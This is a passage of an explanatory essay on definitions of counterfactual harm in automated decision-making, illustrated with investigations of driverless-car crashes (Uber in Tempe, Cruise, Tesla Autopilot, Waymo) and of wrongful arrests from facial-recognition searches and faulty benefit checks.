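Here $U_a$ is a patient's utility if the doctor takes action $a$, and $U_{\bar a}$ is that patient's utility under the default. The $E$ on the right is an average over patients. Taking the maximum with zero keeps one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the risky one. The expected benefit, defined the same way for gains, is 0.3 for the mild drug and 0.4 for the risky one. Benefit minus harm always equals the drug's average utility minus the default's, which is 0.3 for both drugs.

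A program that maximises average survival therefore ranks the two drugs equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets. Designers could instead penalise deaths on the risky drug more heavily, which would work in this example.

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in conditions after which maximising it can lead to a needlessly harmful choice, meaning that another option had at least as much expected utility and less harm. This holds even if the system retrains on the new data. They assume that no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome, that there are at least two alternatives to the default, and that no option's worst result is at least as good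 as another's best.

The proof relies on the same records being possible in different worlds. In another world, everyone who dies on the risky drug might have died anyway, while everyone who dies on the mild drug would have lived without it. The survival rates would still be 50% untreated and 80% on either drug, but the mild drug would be the harmful one. A factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both worlds, so it can't favour the less harmful drug in both.

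The theorem shows that a damaging change in conditions exists, but it doesn't show that one is likely. For the proposed solution, Richens and colleagues assume that the causal model is known, but the survival rates in the example don't determine it. From those rates alone, the harm of either drug could be anywhere from 0 to 20 deaths per 100 patients. The figures of 0 and 10 come from assumptions about how the drugs work.

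The application to real data has the same weakness. It uses a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, taken from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and measures harm relative to taking none. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with $\lambda = 100$ the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%.

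That trade-off is less favorable than it sounds, because the harm was tiny to begin with. With the published parameters, it comes to about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. "Harm" here means only worse symptoms than without the drug, so it excludes side effects. The study is best read as a demonstration of the method, since no trial can observe the same patient on and off the drug at the same time.

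### Worse off than what?

The definition needs a default action for comparison, and the choice of default can determine whether an action counts as harmful. Suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian whom a typical human driver would also have hit. The car did no harm if the default is a typical driver, but it did harm if the default is an attentive driver or no trip at all.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that under this definition the default action can never be harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, even though following the guidelines is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that in this case it should be no treatment.

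Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of well-being. In their account, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and a different action would have led to a better outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were. Holding facts fixed matters in cases like a military drone bombing a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the bombing would show no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack, and conclude that the drone harmed the refugees.

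Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by ignoring the drone's effect on the rebels, but Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves too much freedom in choosing which effects to ignore. Richens and colleagues, in turn, challenge Beckers and colleagues' account with the case of an officer who doesn't rescue a drowning soldier, when enemy snipers would have shot the soldier either way. By their reading, the account implies that the officer harms the soldier. They also argue that the numerical version of the account, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), counts the mild drug as harmful because some patients who die on it would have survived on the risky one.

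Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement over the default as a strength of their account, because it shows what people are really arguing about. In the welfare example, stopping an innocent claimant's payments is a harm if the default is the income the claimant is entitled to. An agency that treated every payment as a favour could call the same decision a failure to benefit, and neither definition determines which default is right.

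A more recent objection is that minimising harm can produce circular rankings. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an example with three options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. The rankings are circular because the rule counts the people who lose without measuring how much they lose, and changes the baseline with each comparison. Richens and colleagues' method measures the size of each loss, and with a fixed default it gives every option a single score, so its rankings can't be circular.

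Sawant and Stensrud's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody can observe the same person's outcome under two different actions, so even a perfect trial usually gives only a range for the harm. They prefer to compare average utilities, which trials can measure, although this again rates the mild and risky drugs as equal. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that if a counterfactual loss has a particular additive form, data can reveal which of two decision rules has the lower expected loss, provided no hidden factors distort the comparison. Harm as Richens and colleagues define it doesn't generally have that form, because it depends jointly on two outcomes for the same person.

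The same limit applies to automated driving. Suppose two driving systems each cut pedestrian deaths from 50 to 20, one by saving 30 people and the other by saving 40 and killing 10 who would have been safe with a human driver. Crash totals can show that both systems save lives, but distinguishing between them takes evidence about individual crashes, including what a human driver would have done.

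## What crash investigators found in cases of death and injury

Automated cars record what their sensors detect, how the software labels each object and when the brakes engage, so investigators can often reconstruct the last few seconds before a crash in detail. The fullest public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The board looks for the causes of accidents and doesn't assign legal blame. It attributed the crash mainly to an inattentive human operator and to Uber's poor management of safety. But its technical findings also describe several design rules, apparently written by hand, that meant the car itself did almost nothing to protect Herzberg.

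### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's car was driving itself around a test loop that the company's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

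| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
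| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled the woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded its record of where she had been and began tracking her as a new object. When the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as traffic does. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path.

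Even the right label might not have been enough. The software gave pedestrians no expected destination unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests, so rarity can't explain the omission. Uber even trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

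By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. The software instead predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, and it had about 48 metres left.

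The unstable labels may well have come from a trained model, and training it differently might have made them steadier, though the NTSB's account doesn't cover how Uber trained it. The rule that discarded the pedestrian's history was a separate problem, because software that kept it could have detected her sideways movement whatever the label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, a fix that doesn't require a new loss function.

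### The rules that held back the brakes

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. The car then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, unless the operator took over. It did not warn her when the second began.

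If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car would then brake as hard as they allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Herzberg's case the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it built in the delay because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid a hazard that didn't exist. The company had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier, so no customer's comfort was at stake that night, though Uber was presumably designing for future customers. Needless braking can also hurt people. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The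 NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms, but they make Uber's worry easier to understand.

Whether the delay was meant for comfort or safety, it traded false alarms against misses, as a decision threshold does. Waiting a second makes sense if a miss does little harm, which would be true if the operator always caught what the software missed. If the operator isn't looking, a miss can kill a pedestrian. Uber's engineers fixed this trade-off in advance with a few numbers, and retraining would not have changed them.

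Removing the one-second delay alone would have done little, though the delay has attracted much of the blame. The car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's limits, so it would only have started its gradual slowdown a second earlier. Based on the recorded speeds, it had about 22 metres left. The table gives rough impact speeds under other rules, assuming that brakes respond instantly, which real brakes do not.

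| What the car does 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened: waits, then sounds an alert | 39 mph |
| Brakes at once, within both of Uber's limits | 30–35 mph |
| Brakes at once at 7 m/s², with no limit on how suddenly | 17 mph |
| Brakes at once as hard as police estimated the car could on that road | Stops just short |

The limit on sudden braking therefore mattered more than the delay, but the preceding four seconds of wrong predictions, when the car could have stopped within its limits, mattered most. The NTSB still singled out the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable as an added risk, and Uber later dropped the rule.

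### The backups in the Tempe car

The car was a modified Volvo with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that Volvo's system and Uber's were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them the car braked enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it would probably have prevented the collision or made her injuries less severe. The system was already installed in the car, and Uber found a way to keep it on after the crash.

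The operator, the remaining safeguard, spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Four nights later, a police officer driving towards the spot could see a colleague standing at the roadside from 637 feet away, nearly twice the distance at which the radar had first detected Herzberg.

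Uber had reason to expect this. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, a tendency the NTSB calls automation complacency. In the year before the crash, Uber had used its in-car cameras to catch 18 operators breaking its rule against phones and had dismissed nine of them. But it checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed videos of the operator in the crash. The company had no safety division and no manager who worked only on the risks of road testing.

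The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

Prosecutors concentrated on the operator. In 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, so it's fair to call her inattention a cause. But Uber had designed the car to rely on her in emergencies when it would not brake, and had barely checked whether she was watching.

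### San Francisco: a car that moved after the collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, then fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

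Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to work out why. Exponent found that the software had registered the frontal collision as a side impact, and was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling out of traffic. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, so nothing stopped the manoeuvre from starting. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

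Pulling over after a minor collision usually protects other people, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a danger. In this case, pulling over protected the traffic behind the car but harmed the person underneath it. An objective that counted harm to third parties could still have favoured pulling over, because the software had no record that anyone was there. Better detection would have helped, and so would a rule to stay put whenever the software lost track of a person. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

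The dispute over what Cruise told regulators damaged the company more than the software did. The day after the crash, its staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show what happened. Connection problems disrupted the video, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

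The Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Three weeks after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise's early written report to NHTSA had also left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false. Regulators can make a company correct a harm that its software doesn't account for, but only if they learn of it, and in this case the company held the best evidence.

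### Key Largo: driver assistance and a bystander

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer the car and control its speed, but a human must supervise it throughout. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on reached a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 60 mph. It went past a stop sign and a flashing red light, crossed the junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was seriously injured.

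The driver said he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. Neither side disputed that he had been careless, but they disagreed over whether Tesla shared responsibility.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was speeding, wasn't looking and was overriding the system, and that no car made in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Lawyers for Angulo and Benavides's family argued that Tesla had built Autopilot for limited-access highways but let drivers turn it on elsewhere. They also argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road, and that Tesla's marketing led people to trust it too much. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third.

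Autopilot did not respond to stop signs or traffic lights at the time, so Tesla had not designed it to handle a junction like this one. More accurate pedestrian detection might have produced an earlier warning, but it probably would not have stopped the car, because the driver's foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' main complaints are about two simpler design choices, where Autopilot would switch on and how it checked that the driver was watching. A map-based restriction could have prevented its use on that road without any change to the model.

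Tesla said it could not find some of the car's data from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. Benavides had not bought the car or agreed to its terms of use, and her family needed a lawsuit and a forensic engineer to learn what the car had recorded.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front, close to students who were getting off, and away along the other side. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), when it opened an investigation. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents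 had already happened.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. That version could wrongly classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then move off to clear the road. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

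As in San Francisco, a rule intended to help other road users put one of them in danger. The cars had reasons both to stop for the bus and to avoid obstructing it, and the software wrongly gave priority to not obstructing it. Waymo's fix reversed the order. If the new prediction method was a trained model, which Waymo didn't specify, it may have been more accurate on average than the old one despite this failure, because school buses with their stop arms out make up a tiny part of all driving.

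Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had become the main source of complaints. It documented 19 violations, including one in which a car paused, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so or planned to.

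An incident after the update had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about it. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

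The software worked well until the human check failed. A loss function that penalised passing school buses more heavily might have made the car less likely to accept the remote staff's answer, but only if Waymo had designed the software to overrule them. Comparing the software with human drivers also makes it look better than it should, because most drivers on that street did worse, but that wouldn't lessen the harm if the car had hit a child.

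In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date when Waymo said the update was complete.

That suggests the fix was incomplete, but the cars may still have improved. The faulty version was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year after the update. If Waymo's cars had passed 20 buses in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 50 weeks, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three-quarters. The real numbers aren't available because NHTSA marked the totals as confidential, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA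 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging if true, but a citation requires someone to record the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. NHTSA has not yet reported what caused the later incidents, so nobody outside the company can tell how many came from software and how many from remote workers' mistakes.

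### A child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

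Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before impact. Using its model of human driving, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the lower speed could easily mean a bruise instead of a broken bone. A fully attentive driver is also a more demanding benchmark than a typical one. But the figures are Waymo's own, and the NTSB has not yet published an impact speed.

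The comparison also seems to take the car's speed as given. A careful person who saw a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have been driving more slowly, and might have stopped in time. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the hour and the children nearby. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby.

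According to the NTSB's measurements, the car was within the 25 mph speed limit, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

So whether the car did better than a human would have depends on which human it is compared with and when the comparison starts. Waymo has a good case if the comparison starts when the girl appeared, but the answer is unclear if it starts as the car approached the school. The choice of a default action, which was also at issue in the dispute over how to define harm, determines here whether the car counts as having reduced the girl's injuries or caused them.

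An objective that undervalues pedestrians could matter more in this case than in any of the others. Nothing in the preliminary findings suggests that a rule or a sensor failed. If something went wrong, it was probably the car's approach speed. A car's normal speed near parked vehicles reflects a trade-off between travel time and other people's safety, and here a lower speed would have delayed an empty car by a few seconds. Waymo may have set that trade-off by hand, or the software may have learned it from data.

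### Deaths in which another car struck first

News reports of deaths "involving" a driverless car cover very different events. In Tempe, an automated car was the only vehicle that hit the victim. In Key Largo, a human driver was overriding part of a driver-assistance system. In other crashes, the automated car may not have contributed to the cause.

In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Two weeks earlier in Los Angeles, a car critically injured a woman pushing a cart across the street. Waymo said the car then swerved into the opposite lane and hit one of its vehicles (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

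Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the first collision, but both rest on early statements, one of them from the company. The Cruise crash also began with another driver hitting a pedestrian, and for the first few weeks many people knew only that part. An automated car that didn't start a crash can still make it worse, so investigators need its records for the seconds before and after the first impact.

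### Frequency and training in the crash records

These investigations are good at finding out how a failure happened. Without the recorded labels, nobody outside Uber would have known that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It would also have seemed, without the recall filing, that the car in the Atlanta incident had failed to recognise a school bus.

Crash investigations can't establish how often such failures happen. Investigators choose cases because someone was hurt or because a video attracted attention. Cases where a car braked in time for a pedestrian rarely appear in any public record, and neither do most near misses. Investigators can therefore describe a fault in detail without knowing whether it occurs once in a thousand miles or once in a hundred million.

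The crash reports also contain very little about training. The NTSB published the limits on braking and the length of the delay in the Uber car, but not the loss function behind its labels or how heavily Uber penalised a missed pedestrian. Hand-written rules may therefore look more important than they are, because an investigator can read a rule in a design document but cannot easily see the effect of a weight in an unpublished training objective. Only the company has the model and data to test for such a weight, which it could do by retraining the model with a larger penalty for missed pedestrians and running the recorded sensor data through it again. If the new model labelled Herzberg correctly three seconds earlier, the old objective would have contributed to the error.

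## Wrongful arrests and false fraud accusations in court and inquiry records

No agency like the NTSB investigates when software leads police to the wrong person. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from lawsuits, which give the arrested person's side and often haven't yet gone to trial. Mistaken accusations of benefit fraud are better documented, because auditors, a parliamentary committee and a royal commission have examined them. Few of these records describe how anyone trained a model. They give much more detail about what officials did with the output and who was harmed when it was wrong.

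### How a face search finds a suspect

Police start with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Facial recognition software converts the face into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. It has already done the same for every photo in a database, such as one of mugshots and driving licence photos. It measures how close the new vector is to each stored one and returns the nearest faces, ranked by similarity score.

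In a face recognition search, some face in the database is always the closest match, even if the culprit isn't there. In that case, everyone on the list of possible matches is innocent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, makes this point in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man. Some systems return nothing when no score passes a threshold, but others always return a list.

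Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of 10 million faces would return about 100 innocent people (10,000,000/100,000). Raising the threshold reduces that number but misses more culprits. The table uses invented hit rates and assumes that the culprit is in the database half the time.

| False-match rate | Innocent people returned per search | Chance of returning a culprit who is in the database | Culprits as a share of everyone returned |
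|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 90% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 70% | 78% |

Even in the last row, more than a fifth of the people returned are innocent. Larger databases raise that share. Florida's FACES system held over 38.5 million images by 2022, so the rate in the first row would produce about 385 false matches, though some people appear in several photos. Blurred or badly lit pictures also raise the error rate.

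The similarity score measures how close two vectors are, so it doesn't solve the problem. A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the photos show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them.

Developers usually train such software on many photos of each person. A typical loss is small when photos of the same person get similar vectors and photos of different people get dissimilar ones. Like log loss, it does not measure the harm to a person wrongly arrested. But penalizing false matches more heavily would mostly have the same effect as a stricter threshold, which police can already choose. Better training could reduce both error rates, though the software would still return lookalikes when the culprit is not in the database.

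### Four arrests

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was the first of these cases to become widely known. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and a face recognition search matched a security-camera image to Williams's driving licence photo. Police then showed a set of photos to a security guard who hadn't witnessed the theft, and the guard picked Williams. He was driving home from work at the time of the theft. In January 2020, according to the ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, officers handcuffed him on his front lawn in front of his wife and their daughters, aged two and five. They held him for about 30 hours.

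Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent far longer in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the lawsuit she filed that September. A woman had used a fake ID at several banks around Fargo. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the face on the ID through facial recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media photo. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant, although, according to her suit, Lipps differed from the woman on the banks' cameras in build, facial features and tattoos.

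Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after her bank records placed her in Tennessee. Part of the delay arose because Tennessee first held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. By the time she got out, she had lost her home and her car. The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

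The photo on a fake ID may not show the person carrying it, so even a correct match would have identified only the person in the photo. Police would still have needed evidence of who had been in the bank.

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter account of the lawsuit over the arrest that followed, reports that the search software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. At least one of these results had to be wrong. The lawsuit doesn't explain why the detective chose Osorio. Police arrested him in January 2025, and he spent just over two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

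The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's suit proceed (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

Dillon's case has the most detailed public record of the four. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to the complaint, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and the search was probably run on these photos, which showed a face partly in shadow and turned away. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

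The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A restaurant manager then picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy that night and hadn't followed the encounter, but she knew the suspect as a regular customer. The officer also had licence-plate camera records checked, and the cameras had recorded neither of Dillon's two vehicles in the county during the three days around the incident.

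The judge who signed the arrest warrant saw the 93% figure and the manager's identification. The application left out the phone call, the plate search, how far away Dillon lived and the fact that the suspect was a regular. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case within weeks.

### How the human checks failed

A face search can bias the photo lineup that is supposed to check it. When the software picks an innocent man because he looks like the culprit, police fill the rest of the lineup with people who look like him. A witness who remembers the culprit will probably find him the closest match, since the others were chosen for resembling him, not the culprit. The witness's choice therefore adds little to the software's match. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person in this way in more than half of the known cases.

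Officers' own comparisons have the same weakness, because the officers are judging whether two people look alike after a search that selected for likeness. The ACLU cites tests in which professional face examiners made errors about 30% of the time on simulated searches, and most detectives have less training than those examiners.

A result's uncertainty can also get lost when people pass the result on. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother whom police jailed for six months over bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, and a recipient ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that facial recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone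 had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, and nobody told them that the recognition had come from software.

Many of the mistakes were easy to spot. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 even though tattoos covered both his arms and the suspect's arms were not covered in tattoos. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her. Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

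Police agencies reply that officers misused a tool that came with clear warnings. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) that the tool's results "are never 'matches'" and that an officer who arrests someone on that basis alone is solely liable. This argument has considerable merit, since checking whether Dillon had been in the right part of Florida would have prevented his arrest, whatever software the police used. Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI* reported that Jacksonville's sheriff had said he would probably throw out an officer who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause.

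But the warnings didn't work. The Jacksonville Beach department's policy described the results as "strictly investigative leads". According to the complaint, though, the policy didn't tell officers what evidence they needed before seeking a warrant, or how to build a lineup after a search. Like Uber with its safety operator, the agency relied on a person to catch the software's errors and did little to make sure the person would.

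### How many cases there are

The ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States as of July 2026. Its published lists don't include Osorio, so the total is at least 16. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville arrest, under the pseudonym "Nick", which may be a seventeenth. Wessler had earlier counted seven.

Part of that growth comes from old cases coming to light. Maryland's warrants led to Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021, but the public didn't hear of it until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. More such arrests from recent years probably remain unreported.

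Other cases may never surface, because a suspect can't blame a face search without knowing that one took place. The criminal complaint against Osorio mentioned only "investigatory tools". In an appeal about a Cleveland homicide, the ACLU of Ohio objected that police had hidden their reliance on a face search when applying for a search warrant. A defendant who learns of the search may still lack the records to challenge it. Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville officers arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, said FACES had misidentified him, but he couldn't get enough information about the search to test that claim. He isn't on the ACLU's list, and he may or may not have been innocent.

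The number of arrests is therefore a minimum, and calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to the right person. Sixteen errors would be a very good record alongside a million correct identifications, but a terrible one alongside a hundred.

Most of the people wrongly arrested were Black. Yu and Wessler connect this to studies that found higher false-match rates for people of colour. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in US government tests, and that Dillon is white. Reducing these differences would help, but might not remove the disparity in arrests. If Black people make up a larger share of a mugshot database than of the population, they will also be overrepresented among false matches, even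 when the false-match rate is the same for every face.

### When the face check is for benefits

Welfare agencies also use face recognition, but there the harm comes from missed matches rather than false ones. When American states began using a company called ID.me to verify people claiming unemployment benefits, the software compared each claimant's face with their own ID, so a missed match could cut off an honest claimant. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes the case of Bill Baine, who went months without benefits after the software failed to recognise him. The wait for a video appointment stayed at 2 hours and 47 minutes for weeks.

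The number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the change. Some of the people who stopped receiving them were presumably committing fraud, but nobody knows how many, like Baine, were not. An agency that measured success by the fall in payments would have counted him as a case of prevented fraud.

### Michigan: fraud findings without a human decision

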